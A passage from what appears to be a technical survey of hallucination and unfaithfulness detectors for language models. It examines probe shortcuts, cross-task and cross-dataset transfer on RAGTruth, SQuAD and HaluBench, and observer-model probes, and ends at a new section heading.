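A detector that matches the rule's score does not necessarily rely on the task. Even a perfect detector would give overviews higher scores on average, because more of them are unfaithful. To show that the shortcut is available, Dubanowska and colleagues trained a logistic regression on Llama-2-7B-Chat's last-layer hidden state to recognize the data-to-text task, whose prompts contain JSON records. It made no errors on the test set, with an AUROC of 1.0. Any probe trained on all three tasks could therefore use the task as a cue, though the experiment does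 not show that any particular probe does. The result is also weak evidence about ReDeEP, which uses a small set of derived scores instead of raw hidden states. Its weak scores within tasks are better evidence.

The same problem affects some of the evidence for ReDeEP's theory. Sun and colleagues compared faithful and unfaithful answers in the RAGTruth training set and found that 1,006 of Llama-2-7B-Chat's 1,024 heads had higher source-resemblance scores on the faithful ones. They took this to mean that the model uses the source less when it writes unfaithful text. But the unfaithful group contains far more overviews written from JSON records, and prose about a restaurant may resemble its JSON record less than a summary resembles its article. Their intervention experiment avoids this problem. Disturbing the attention of heads that tend to copy text worsened the model's predictions on faithful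 answers more than disturbing other heads did. This is evidence that the copying heads help the model use the source, but not that they separate faithful from unfaithful answers within a task.

Hidden states carry some signal within each task. A plain logistic regression on the 7B model scored 0.690 on questions, 0.656 on data-to-text and 0.638 on summaries, above ReDeEP on all three. It scored 0.795 on the pooled data, so pooling inflates its score too.

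Splitting the results by task doesn't remove every shortcut, because RAGTruth also mixes outputs from six generators. Niu and colleagues report unfaithful text in 48 of GPT-4's 989 answers to questions and in 510 of Llama-2-7B-Chat's. Ranking the question-answering outputs only by which model wrote them gives an AUROC of about 0.73. Volodichev and colleagues' scores of 0.84 to 0.86 on that part of RAGTruth are well above this, but if their test answers came from all six generators, those scores should be compared with 0.73 rather than 0.5.

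### From one task to another, and to SQuAD

Dubanowska and colleagues then trained detectors on one RAGTruth task and tested them on the others. The table gives the AUROC they report for a linear probe and for SAPLMA, both on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Detector | Trained on | Questions | Data-to-text | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Questions | 0.572 | 0.514 | 0.533 |
| Linear probe | Data-to-text | 0.560 | 0.556 | 0.446 |
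| Linear probe | Summaries | 0.528 | 0.511 | 0.601 |
| SAPLMA | Questions | 0.584 | 0.593 | 0.567 |
| SAPLMA | Data-to-text | 0.458 | 0.533 | 0.559 |
| SAPLMA | Summaries | 0.479 | 0.653 | 0.566 |

On tasks they were not trained on, the linear probe averages 0.515, which is close to guessing, and SAPLMA averages 0.552. Most results on Llama-3-8B are similar, but a random forest, which combines many decision trees, does better. It scores 0.634 on questions when trained on data-to-text and 0.615 when trained on summaries, compared with 0.739 when trained on questions.

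To test transfer to another dataset, they used SQuAD, in which people wrote questions about Wikipedia passages. Detectors trained on all of RAGTruth scored 0.514 (linear probe), 0.552 (SAPLMA) and 0.503 (random forest) on SQuAD. A linear probe trained on SQuAD scored 0.506 on RAGTruth's questions, 0.541 on data-to-text and 0.492 on summaries. The failure on questions is the most striking, because in both datasets the task is to answer from a short passage.

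Dubanowska and colleagues conclude that the detectors respond to cues specific to a task or dataset. They add that new methods might do better, and that existing ones might work for particular pairs of datasets or for a narrower kind of error.

### How much of the failure is lost transfer

In the cross-task table, the linear probe and SAPLMA score poorly even on the task they were trained on, averaging 0.576 and 0.561, so they have little performance to lose when the task changes. SAPLMA loses about 0.01 on average, and its best score, 0.653, is on a task it wasn't trained on. These figures are better evidence that the detectors are weak than that they fail to transfer.

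The design of the cross-task test made the detectors weaker than they needed to be. Dubanowska and colleagues used the layer and settings that had performed best on all three tasks together. A probe scores higher on the pooled data if it recognizes data-to-text prompts, so this choice may favor layers where the task is easy to identify. When trained and tested on the same task, the linear probe scored 0.572, 0.556 and 0.601 here, compared with 0.690, 0.656 and 0.638 elsewhere in the study. Choosing the layer using only the training task would make the test fairer.

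The results of moving to SQuAD are mixed. ReDeEP scored 0.516 both there and in the experiments confined to SQuAD, but that score was already too low to fall much further. ReDeEP also depends on settings tuned to each dataset. The linear probe's score on SQuAD fell from 0.686 when it was trained on SQuAD to 0.514 when it was trained on RAGTruth.

The meaning of the label changed along with the dataset. For SQuAD, the model wrote the answers, and Llama-3-70B judged them against reference answers written by people. One reference answer is "Beer pong", whereas RAGTruth's answers to questions average 119 words. A correct answer with an unsupported extra detail could pass the SQuAD judge and still count as unfaithful under RAGTruth's standard. The probe's drop in performance therefore combines the effects of changing the dataset, the answer length and the meaning of the label.

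Another doubt is that several of the reported AUROC values seem to have been calculated from yes-or-no predictions rather than from the detector's scores. One of the probes reads features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. When trained and tested on questions, this probe caught 41 of the 52 unfaithful answers and wrongly flagged 37 of the 98 faithful ones. An AUROC calculated from those yes-or-no predictions would be (1 + 41/52 − 37/98) / 2 = 0.7055, which is exactly the reported value.

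This matters because a yes-or-no prediction depends on a threshold. In five of its six changes of task, the same probe flagged every answer or nearly every answer, and in the sixth its recall is again reported as 1. It scored between 0.500 and 0.505 in all six. A detector that flags everything gets 0.5 on this calculation even if its underlying scores rank the answers perfectly. The linear probe's AUROC also seems to come from yes-or-no predictions, because in eight of the nine cells of the cross-task table it matches the probe's reported recall, apparently averaged over both classes, to two decimals. The linear probe's result on SQuAD could therefore reflect a bad threshold, a bad ranking or both. SAPLMA's AUROC seems to come from its scores, because it is above 0.5 even where SAPLMA flagged everything.

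The evidence for the task shortcut is therefore stronger than the evidence that transfer is close to random. Easily checked arithmetic shows that pooled RAGTruth scores are a poor measure of how well detectors identify unfaithful text. The cross-task results could mean that detectors learn dataset-specific cues, but weak probes, poorly chosen layers and misplaced thresholds could also explain them.

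### Removing the source from the input

We can test more directly what a detector relies on by removing part of its input. The same sentence can be faithful to one document and unfaithful to another. In one RAGTruth example, a model wrote that an Indian restaurant in Santa Barbara had free WiFi, although the record listed WiFi as "no". If the record had listed free WiFi, the sentence would have been faithful. A detector that sees only the sentence must give it the same score in both cases.

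Magata and Shimomura, in *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, used this idea to test detectors that read a model's hidden states as it processes a finished answer. They ran the model on three versions of each input: the answer alone, the question and answer, and the question, source and answer together. If a detector compares the answer with the source, its performance should fall sharply when the source is missing.

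Their main test used PHANTOM, a set of questions about long financial filings. With the full input, a probe on the hidden states reached an AUPRC of 0.97. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision (the share of flagged answers that are unfaithful) against recall (the share of unfaithful answers flagged). Random scores give an AUPRC about equal to the base rate, so Magata and Shimomura measured how much of the gain over that baseline remained without the question and source:

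(answer-only AUPRC − baseline) / (full-input AUPRC − baseline) = 0.806.

If half the answers were unfaithful, the baseline would be 0.5 and the answer-only AUPRC would be about 0.88. Most of the probe's apparent skill would come from the answer, and the question and source together would add about 0.09. Magata and Shimomura call this a mixed case because the source and question contribute something.

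The answer-only result was even closer to the full result on a second set, for which Gemini 2.5 Flash had written false answers of specified types to existing questions that already had sources and correct answers. The probe may have learned to tell Gemini's deliberate errors from the original answers by their style. On TruthfulQA, a set of short answers written by people with no source text, the answer-only signal was much weaker, and adding the question gave a small but consistent gain. TruthfulQA's labels mark incorrect text, so this contrast is stronger evidence about how people built the datasets than about faithfulness. Controls with shuffled labels and hashed answers indicated that the signal came from the wording of the answers and not from a simple leak in the experimental code.

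Answer length is an obvious cue of this kind in PHANTOM. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, compared 15,443 pairs of faithful and unfaithful answers from the dataset. The unfaithful answers average 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. The shortest unfaithful answer has 28 words, while half the faithful answers have 25 or fewer. The reported quartiles imply that a rule based only on word count would have an AUROC of at least about 0.69. A language model's hidden states reflect length, so a probe could use it to identify unfaithful answers without using the filing.

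Answer length can be linked to unfaithfulness even when the way a dataset was made didn't create the link. In RAGTruth, where models wrote their answers in the ordinary way, Niu and colleagues found that longer answers generally contain more unfaithful spans. A longer answer has more room for errors. But the strength of the relationship depends on the task and on the model that wrote the answer, so a detector that relies on length will do well in some settings and badly in others. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that simple rules based on answer length can rival complex detectors.

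A detector can also learn shortcuts from the question, such as that models usually get questions about obscure people wrong. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, developed a way to estimate how much of a detector's score comes from the question alone. They found that existing detectors rely heavily on this information, which helps on the benchmark but does not carry over to other domains.

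However, signals in the answer alone are not always superficial. In an experiment in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), researchers removed the question, ran the model on the answer alone and gave the new hidden states to an existing probe. Some of the probe's predictions changed a great deal, while others hardly changed. The researchers attribute the stable predictions to information about truth in the answer itself. For instance, a model may have learned enough about a city to represent a false claim about it differently from a true one. Such a signal could transfer well for incorrect text, but it would miss an answer that is true but unsupported, like the 2016 date in the summary about London's mayoral candidate.

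### PARALLAX and the construction of benchmarks

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) ran a much broader audit of 22 detection methods, using six datasets and 12 models from 3.8B to 72B parameters. They tested all 22 methods on Llama-3.3-70B but only a few on the other models. Their labels mix unfaithful and incorrect text, since some datasets supply a source and others ask for facts or legal knowledge.

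Hussain and Kantarcioglu's main criticism concerns four of the datasets: HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a legal set. They say the usual setup for these puts a correct and a false answer into the prompt instead of letting the model write one. As a control, they measured how similar the two answers are in wording. This text-only score had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal set, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. They argue that an internal detector that scores no higher may be picking up surface differences in the text.

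The control is hard to interpret because its formula, as printed, gives one number for each pair of answers, so it is unclear how it ranks one answer above the other. The control also requires the reference answer, which nobody has when checking a new output. In a second, more convincing experiment, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own detector, DRIFT, scored 0.96 on HaluEval in the usual setup and 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers. Some of that drop may occur because a model's natural mistakes are probably subtler than false answers written for a benchmark.

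DRIFT is a linear probe that averages the hidden states of the answer's tokens at each of four layers, between 60% and 85% of the way up the model, and uses the differences between each pair of layers as input. The SAPLMA in this comparison is also a linear probe, but it uses only the last token at one layer. In *Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories*, Lee and Yoshinaga describe the original SAPLMA as having three hidden layers of its own.

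These two probes did well on HaluBench, where Hussain and Kantarcioglu say the text contains no answer for a detector to exploit. On Llama-3.3-70B, DRIFT scored 0.915 and SAPLMA 0.911, and both averaged 0.879 across the 12 models. A version of DRIFT that joins the hidden states instead of taking their differences also scored 0.911. Training on labeled examples and reading upper layers seems to matter more than the probe's design. With a single layer, DRIFT scored 0.741 at 20% of the way up the model and 0.898 at 85%. Most methods that need no labels scored 0.68 or less.

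DRIFT's results are the best evidence in the audit that internal detectors find more than artifacts, but its advantage over the text-only control on HaluBench is only about 0.14. That margin uses the control's score of 0.77 from the main results. A figure in the same paper puts the control at about 0.50, which makes the advantage look larger. Each of the 12 models also had its own newly fitted probe, so the consistent scores across models are not evidence of transfer.

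*Token-Guard* (2026) lists six source datasets for HaluBench, including HaluEval and RAGTruth. If the sources differ in their rates of unfaithful text, a probe could score higher by recognizing which source an example came from, as it could by recognizing the task in RAGTruth. The HaluEval part also contains answers from ChatGPT, so the tested model did not freely write all the text in HaluBench.

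This overlap also affects the transfer results. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained DRIFT on each dataset and tested it on the other five. The highest score was 0.725, from HaluEval to HaluBench, and none of the other 29 scores was above 0.602. They describe the highest score as transfer between datasets of the same kind, yet they classify HaluEval as having answers in the prompt and HaluBench as not having them. Shared material is a more likely explanation, since one dataset is a source for the other.

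Probes trained on RAGTruth, MedHallu and the legal set scored far below chance on HaluBench, at 0.307, 0.327 and 0.346 respectively. They picked up a difference between the two classes but tended to reverse the labels, as one would expect if they had learned a cue, such as length or style, that goes with opposite labels in different datasets.

On RAGTruth itself, DRIFT scored 0.47 and SAPLMA 0.46. Hussain and Kantarcioglu state that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 and call the dataset an unsolved benchmark for internal detectors, but their own results include one method at 0.78 and another at 0.39. They used only 500 of RAGTruth's 17,790 answers and trained on 400 of them, while DRIFT takes 49,164 numbers per answer as input. Dubanowska and colleagues' simple probe found a modest signal in each task on the 7B model. The near-chance results in *PARALLAX* more plausibly reflect too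 little training data than a missing signal.

### Controls for a claim of transfer

The first control is to report results separately for each task, and for each generator if the dataset has several. Chuang and colleagues reported Lookback Lens results by task, so the task shortcut cannot explain them. Reports should also give the number of faithful and unfaithful test answers, because a score based on 27 faithful overviews can easily be off by 0.1.

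Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing every detector with naive rules and with a simple linear probe. In a transfer test, the naive rule should be fitted and tested on the same data as the detector. If long answers are more often unfaithful in both datasets, a word-count rule fitted on the first will also work on the second, and a detector that has learned only length will seem to transfer. Useful baselines include rules based on the task, the model that generated the text, the length of the answer and the share of its phrases that appear in the source.

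A hidden-state probe is easy to test without the source, but the lookback ratio cannot be tested this way because it is undefined when there is no source to attend to. Both can be tested by keeping the answer and changing the source, for instance by editing the restaurant's record to list free WiFi. A detector of unfaithful text should then change its score for the sentence about WiFi, which features of the answer alone cannot cause.

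Finally, the detector needs to be tested on a dataset that was not used to train it or choose its layers and settings, and that shares no source material with the training set. The new labels should mean the same thing as the old ones. Training a second detector on the new dataset shows roughly what score is achievable there. Without that comparison, ReDeEP's 0.516 on SQuAD would look like a failure to transfer, even though the method did no better in experiments on SQuAD alone.

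## The view that one fixed model should read every other model's answers

Moving an internal detector to a new generator usually requires a mapping or retraining, and neither is possible when the generator's weights are secret. A third group of researchers proposes keeping the detector, a probe, on one open-weight observer model that reads every generator's answers.

Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, give the clearest reason to expect one fixed model to be able to judge other models' answers. They treat unfaithfulness as a mismatch between an answer and its source, and not just a product of the model that wrote the answer. The claim that a restaurant has free WiFi contradicts a record that lists WiFi as "no", whether GPT-4, Llama 2 or a person made the claim. A reader needs only the record and the claim to see the contradiction.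 The argument is weaker for incorrect text, because the facts needed to check a statement may not appear in the text, and the model reading it must then have learned them in training.

*Sample Transform Cost-Based Training-Free Hallucination Detector for Large Language Models* (2026) traces a version of the idea to Sriramanan and colleagues (2024), who extracted features by running a closed model's output through an accessible one. O'Neill and colleagues called the idea the "observer paradigm" in 2025. Both O'Neill's team and Singh's probed a separate model before Rathmayr and colleagues, who wrote that they knew of no earlier work that did so.

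### How an observer produces a score

Rathmayr and colleagues join the retrieved passages, the question and the finished answer into one text, with the word "Response:" before the answer. They run the observer on this text once and average the answer's hidden states at one layer into a single list of numbers, h.

They leave out the hidden states of the source's tokens. The observer processes text from left to right, so these states are the same whether a faithful or an unfaithful answer follows. Any sign of a mismatch has to appear in the answer's hidden states, where the attention heads have brought in information from the source.

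Three calculations turn h into a score. The first puts all the numbers on a common scale, using each one's mean m and standard deviation s over the training answers:

z = (h − m) / s.

The second, principal component analysis, replaces z with 512 weighted sums of its entries, chosen to preserve as much of the variation between answers as possible. If P is the grid of those weights, the result is x = Pz. The third is the usual logistic regression, p = σ(w·x + b). Since every step before σ only multiplies and adds, the three collapse into one:

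w·x + b = v·h + c, where v = (Pᵀw) / s and c = b − v·m.

The finished detector is therefore an ordinary linear probe with one weight for each number in the hidden state. The 512 sums matter only during training, where they reduce the number of values to fit from as many as 5,121 to 513. With Qwen2.5-14B as the observer, a probe trained without the sums scored 0.9995 on its training answers but only 0.801 on the test answers. Using the sums raised the test score to 0.894. A well-chosen penalty on large weights worked at least as well, giving between 0.886 and 0.900 across the observers. This supports the suspicion that the near-chance RAGTruth scores in *PARALLAX* came from too little training data.

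### One probe and six generators

Rathmayr and colleagues fitted probes for four observers on the whole RAGTruth training set. On the test set, AUROC was 0.879 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.884 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.888 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.894 for Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows the 14B observer's results by generator, along with those of LettuceDetect-large, the classifier that reads only the text.

| Generator | Unfaithful answers | LettuceDetect-large | Observer probe |
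|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.767 | 0.811 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10.2% | 0.731 | 0.824 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 55.8% | 0.882 | 0.886 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 50.2% | 0.820 | 0.842 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 46.0% | 0.885 | 0.916 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 38.0% | 0.873 | 0.865 |
| Average of the six | 34.9% | 0.826 | 0.857 |
| All answers together | 34.9% | 0.864 | 0.894 |

One set of weights works on all six generators, including the two closed ones. The average of 0.857 is a fairer summary than the pooled score of 0.894, because telling generators apart can raise the pooled score. Ranking the test answers only by which model wrote them gives an AUROC of about 0.72, calculated from the shares in the table.

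Each generator's score still mixes three tasks with different base rates. The probe beats a rule that uses only the task by 0.13 on Llama-2-7B-Chat and by 0.11 on the 13B model. These margins are solid but much smaller than the probe's margin over 0.5. Answer length explains little of the result. Length alone scores 0.664, and when Rathmayr and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, the probe's pooled score fell from 0.894 to 0.881.

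LettuceDetect also works on any generator, because it never reads a model's internals. The gain from using the observer's hidden states is therefore only the probe's lead over LettuceDetect, about 0.03 on average. The two methods make some different mistakes, and a weighted average of their scores reaches a mean of 0.896 across the six generators.

All six generators supplied training answers, so the table does not show how the probe would do on a new generator. In the first of three controls, Rathmayr and colleagues compared probes trained with and without a given generator's answers, keeping the training sets equal in size. Probes trained without them scored 0.002 to 0.004 higher on that generator, depending on the observer. But every RAGTruth input has an answer from each of the six models, so these probes had still been trained on the test inputs, paired with other models' answers. The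 second control also excluded those inputs from training. Scores then changed by −0.003 on average, and by −0.018 to +0.013 for individual generators. Keeping the training sets equal in size also changes how many answers the other generators contribute. The third control measured this effect, which was only 0.001.

Rathmayr and colleagues conclude that leaving a generator out of the training set lowers performance by no more than about 0.02. But this test is easier than it sounds, because every generator except Mistral has a close relative in the set. Without Llama-2-13B, the set still contains answers from the 7B and 70B versions, and without GPT-4 it still contains GPT-3.5's. A harder test would leave out the whole Llama family or use answers from a current model, whose errors are probably rarer and less obvious.

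A fixed observer does not remove the effects of a new task or dataset. Without further training, the four probes scored between 0.837 and 0.943 on HaluEval's questions, but 0.682 to 0.804 on its dialogues and 0.643 to 0.704 on its summaries. RAGTruth contains no dialogue, which may explain the lower dialogue scores, but it does contain summaries, and the probes' scores still fell by between 0.10 and 0.17 on those. The high scores on questions may also overstate the method's accuracy, since the text-only control in *PARALLAX* showed how easily HaluEval's false answers can be identified from their wording.

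### Whether larger observers read better

Singh and colleagues tested seven observers with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They used many measurements rather than raw hidden states, chiefly how much each attention head attends to the source and how widely it spreads that attention. Several classifiers together produced the score. AUROC on held-out RAGTruth answers ranged from 0.814 to 0.837, and Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 0.825, above Llama-3-8B at 0.819.

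Part of this agreement arises because some inputs are the same whichever observer reads the text. These include the answer's relative length, its word overlap with the source, and the score from HHEM, a separate text classifier from Vectara. Singh and colleagues also list similar scores for all six generators, but their processed data did not record which model wrote each answer. The six "generators" are artificial groups of 377 answers, so the comparison gives no evidence about generators.

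Obeso and colleagues tested much more directly whether one model can read another's answers, though with a different label. They used five models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B. They trained a probe for each model on that model's own long answers, then tested every probe on all five models' answers. Alongside each probe they trained a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra weights that changes how the model processes text. Most scores on another model's answers were within 0.02 to 0.04 of the scores on a model's own answers.

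Larger readers did better on every generator's answers, and larger generators' answers were harder for every reader to judge. Obeso and colleagues suggest that large models state facts that a smaller reader never learned and so cannot tell from inventions. They also caution that larger models received larger adapters, which may explain some of their advantage.

This explanation fits their labels, which mark incorrect text. A name, date or citation counted as false if the web search did not support it or found too little information. A human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. Obeso and colleagues say they do not target text that contradicts a supplied source. Their result is good evidence that one model can recognize another's invented facts, but it doesn't show that a model can check an answer against a document.

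Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, found a similar pattern on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers. They labeled an answer correct if it contained the expected text, so these labels also concern truth. Their detector adds a few trained vectors to the input of a frozen model and applies a linear probe to one of the model's hidden states. They trained a separate detector on each model's own answers. They first compared Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters, then compared the two larger ones with Gemma 3 12B.

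Each detector generally did best on answers written by the model whose hidden states it read. But for any given generator, the best detector was typically the one that read Qwen3-32B's hidden states, even when another model had written the answers. The first result is weak evidence that models have a special advantage in reading their own answers, because each detector was also trained on its own model's style of answer. The second result compares detectors on the same answers, and there the reader's size mattered more than whether it had written them.

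Size seems to matter more for detecting incorrect text than unfaithful text. On unfaithful text, scores differed by only 0.015 across the four observers in Rathmayr and colleagues' study and by 0.023 across the seven in Singh and colleagues'. This may be because a small model can compare a sentence with a record but cannot recall a fact it never learned. Training could also explain the difference, since the two studies that found a clear benefit from size both trained additions to the reader, while the other two left it unchanged. In Mrykhin and Malykh's results on TriviaQA, scores rose with size only when trained vectors were added. From the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, plain linear probes scored 0.766, 0.762 and 0.755, and probes with the trained vectors scored 0.793, 0.856 and 0.868. Separating these explanations would require testing both kinds of probe on both incorrect and unfaithful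 text.

### Finding where an unsupported span begins

In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) took on the harder task of finding the exact token where an unsupported span begins. They took Mistral-7B-Instruct's answers to RAGTruth questions and compared classifiers that use Mistral's own internal activations with the same kinds of classifiers that use activations from SmolLM2-1.7B, which is about a quarter of Mistral's size. Only 57 of the 11,914 test tokens begin an unsupported span, so random scores would give an AUPRC of 0.005.

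| Classifier | Mistral reads its own answers | SmolLM2 reads Mistral's answers |
|---|---|---|
| MLP (each token separately) | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| BiLSTM (whole sequence) | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| BiLSTM with label constraints | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| The same, with attention | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| BERT with label constraints | 0.043 | 0.079 |

SmolLM2, the smaller outside model, has the highest score, 0.242 against 0.221 for Mistral, but Mistral does better with the two simplest classifiers. Both scores are low. The best classifier's reported recall corresponds to 11 of the 57 starting points for SmolLM2 and 12 for Mistral. All the results come from a single training run.

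The choice of layers adds further doubt. Gupta and Buscaldi read ten parts of each model, chosen by comparing average activations for faithful and unfaithful text. When they chose the parts at random instead, in a test of SmolLM2 on its own answers, the MLP's score rose from 0.330 to 0.380. That rise is more than twice the gap between SmolLM2 and Mistral in the main comparison, so better layers for Mistral could easily reverse the order. The experiment supports the modest conclusion that a small observer can do about as well as the generator here, and Gupta and Buscaldi present it as preliminary.

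### Whether the generator's own states add information

If probing a model that only reads the text works as well as probing the model that wrote it, the probe may be detecting features of the text rather than anything specific to how the model produced it. This challenges a common interpretation, that internal detectors reveal that a model "knows" it is making something up.

There is a general reason to expect that a generator's own hidden states have no special advantage for detecting unfaithful text. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) describes how to rebuild these states by feeding the prompt and answer back through the model, so they contain nothing that the text and the model's weights do not already determine. Whether the answer is unfaithful depends only on the source and the answer. The generator's states can make a mismatch between the two easier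 for a simple probe to detect, but they can't add evidence that is missing from the text, and another model's states may make the mismatch just as easy to detect.

Incorrect text is different because the generator's hidden states could carry a sign of guessing that an observer lacks. Suppose a model is asked for a singer's birthplace and answers "Leeds". Its weights determine whether it recalled the fact or picked a plausible city, but the answer looks the same either way.

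Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this by training probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using the hidden states of either that model or another one as it read the question. The probes had no access to an answer or a source text. On full test sets, a model's own states gave no reliable advantage. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe could do well by learning which questions are hard for all the models.

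Ashuach and colleagues therefore scored the same probes only on questions where exactly one of the two models was right. On factual questions, probes that read a model's own states had a small advantage. In a version of the test that included Qwen3-32B, the advantage on TriviaQA was between 0.015 and 0.034 AUROC. They had no advantage in mathematics, where difficulty may depend more on the structure of the problem than on what a particular model remembers.

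The selected questions make the advantage look more useful than it is. If another model's hidden states reflect that model's own chance of success, the signal is misleading on every question where only one model is right. For Gemma-2-9B on TriviaQA, the reported figures imply scores of about 0.53 for the model's own states and 0.50 for the best alternative, both close to chance. The experiment shows that models carry some private information about their factual recall, but a practical detector would gain little from it.

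Another way to control for hard questions is to compare two answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that a signal in the hidden states remains under this comparison, but that across different questions the hidden states did not outperform every reader of the visible text. The paper's labels also measure correctness.

The choice of text-only method to compare against matters a great deal in such experiments. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had models write conclusions from logical premises, then used ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and completeness, to predict whether it was correct. With careful labels and a 4B model, these features scored 0.947 on new cases, against 0.818 for a probe on the hidden states of the model that wrote the conclusion. The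 models often failed by writing fragments, which anyone can spot without access to the models' internals.

None of this settles the question for unfaithful text, because nobody has compared a probe of the generator's own states with an observer probe on RAGTruth under matched conditions. Rathmayr and colleagues acknowledge that they did not probe the generators' own states. The closest available comparison is on Llama-2-7B-Chat's test answers, where Dubanowska and colleagues' probe of the model's own states scored 0.795 and the observer probe scored 0.842. But the observer probe was trained on about six times as many answers, and the two probes read different layers and positions.

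A fair experiment would train every probe on the same labeled answers in the same way and change only the model that reads them. Let A(r, g) be the AUROC of reader r on answers written by generator g. For two models, the average advantage of reading one's own answers is

[A(1, 1) + A(2, 2) − A(1, 2) − A(2, 1)] / 2.

Suppose model 1 scores 0.90 on its own answers and 0.86 on model 2's, while model 2 scores 0.82 on its own and 0.84 on model 1's. The average advantage of reading one's own answers is then (0.90 + 0.82 − 0.86 − 0.84) / 2 = 0.01. Model 1 is the better reader of both sets of answers, and its own answers are easier to judge, but the formula cancels both effects. RAGTruth's four open-weight generators form six pairs that researchers could compare this way, separately for each task. Since all four answered the same inputs, researchers could also compare a faithful and an unfaithful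 answer to the same source.

### What the observer's probe may be detecting

An observer can give useful scores without comparing the answer with the source. O'Neill and colleagues trained their probes on news summaries in which a GPT-4.1 model had rewritten one sentence, either accurately or with an invented detail. The probe reached an F1 of 0.99 on CNN/DM, but they acknowledge that sentences written on instruction may have recognizable patterns. They also built ContraTales, a set of short stories with logical contradictions, such as a bald man going for a haircut. The probe on Gemma-2-9B scored 0.75 on these stories, compared with the 0.67 it would get by flagging every ending if half of the endings are contradictory.

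This probe may partly detect repetition. When O'Neill and colleagues ran it on a million passages of unrelated text, the passages it scored as most faithful consistently contained repeated phrases. They then added the probe's direction to Gemma-2-2B's hidden state as the model began a summary, which raised the share of unfaithful summaries to 86% and cut repetition to below 5%. Subtracting it left 35% of summaries unfaithful but raised repetition to 84%. Text that repeats its source is usually faithful, so a probe that relied on repetition would do well on news but badly on a faithful paraphrase or a false sentence built from the source's own words.

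Villuri and colleagues measured the problem in a setting with exact labels. Qwen3-0.6B read a set of premises and a conclusion it had not written, and a probe on its hidden states predicted whether the conclusion followed. The probe scored 0.962 with the right premises, 0.828 when trained and tested with premises from another case, and 0.817 with none. Much of the signal therefore came from the conclusion alone. The probe spotted negated sentences especially easily, scoring 0.933 without premises. When the false conclusion kept the same words and only swapped the roles of two things, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. The observer does use the source in these cases, so such role swaps would make a good test for detectors trained on RAGTruth.

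Observers also do much worse when asked directly than when their hidden states are probed. Rathmayr and colleagues asked each of their four observers whether any part of the response lacked support and used the probability of "Yes" as a score. AUROC was between 0.418 and 0.728, at least 0.166 below the probe on the same model. They take this as evidence that the hidden state contains information missing from the model's stated verdict. However, they used only one untuned prompt, and the probe had also learned from the training answers how RAGTruth's annotators apply their rules. A model that has never seen those labels has no basis for applying, for instance, the annotators' convention for empty Yelp fields.

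The gap was far smaller in Villuri and colleagues' logic task, which has no such conventions. A 4B model's preference for "YES" over "NO" scored 0.979, and the probe scored 0.989. This suggests that much of the observer probe's advantage on RAGTruth comes from supervised training on that dataset, and less of it from knowledge that the model fails to express.

### What an observer cannot see

The observer doesn't have the generator's weights, so it can compute its own probabilities but not the ones the generator gave to the chosen words and their alternatives. This matters most for incorrect text, where probability spread across several names may be a sign that the generator was guessing.

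Missing text is a more serious problem for judging faithfulness. A company's system may give its model hidden instructions, earlier conversation or retrieved passages that the observer never receives. If the answer relies on them, it will look unsupported even when it is faithful to what the generator was given. Truncation has the same effect. Singh and colleagues cut each source to 1,200 characters in training, so their observers could not check statements that relied on later parts of the document.

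The observer also adds computation because it has to process the source and answer, while a probe on the generator can use hidden states the model already produces as it writes. On an A100 data-center processor, the observer's processing took an average of 60 milliseconds per answer for Qwen2.5-3B and 198 for Qwen2.5-14B. That is still far less computation than generating several more answers and checking whether they agree.

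### Why a fixed observer does not show that probes transfer

The observer and its probe stay the same when the generator changes, so success shows only that the probe can handle text from different generators. It is no evidence that the probe's weights would work on another model's hidden states. The same is true of the cross-model results of Obeso and colleagues and of Mrykhin and Malykh, who used each probe only with the model it was trained on.

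Rathmayr and colleagues expect a probe to fail on another observer because the two models' hidden states are not aligned. A probe trained on one of their four observers cannot be applied to another without a mapping, since the hidden states have four different lengths, from 2,048 to 5,120 numbers. Even on the same observer, AUROC fell by between 0.02 and 0.16 when they accidentally ran the model at a different numerical precision from the one used in training.

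Villuri and colleagues describe an apparent counterexample, a probe trained on Qwen3-0.6B that scored 0.990 when applied to Phi-3.5-mini. But the same weights cannot fit both models, because Qwen's hidden states have 1,024 numbers and Phi's have 3,072. The score more likely comes from a new probe fitted on Phi's states for the same task, which would show that both models carry the signal but not that they store it in the same place.

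Replacing an observer therefore means training a new probe. The labeled answers remain usable. According to Rathmayr and colleagues, extracting new hidden states takes under an hour per model, and an unfamiliar architecture also requires a search for the best layer. This may be little work for someone who monitors many generators, since they need to replace the observer only when they choose to.

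## Whether heads and hidden dimensions correspond between models

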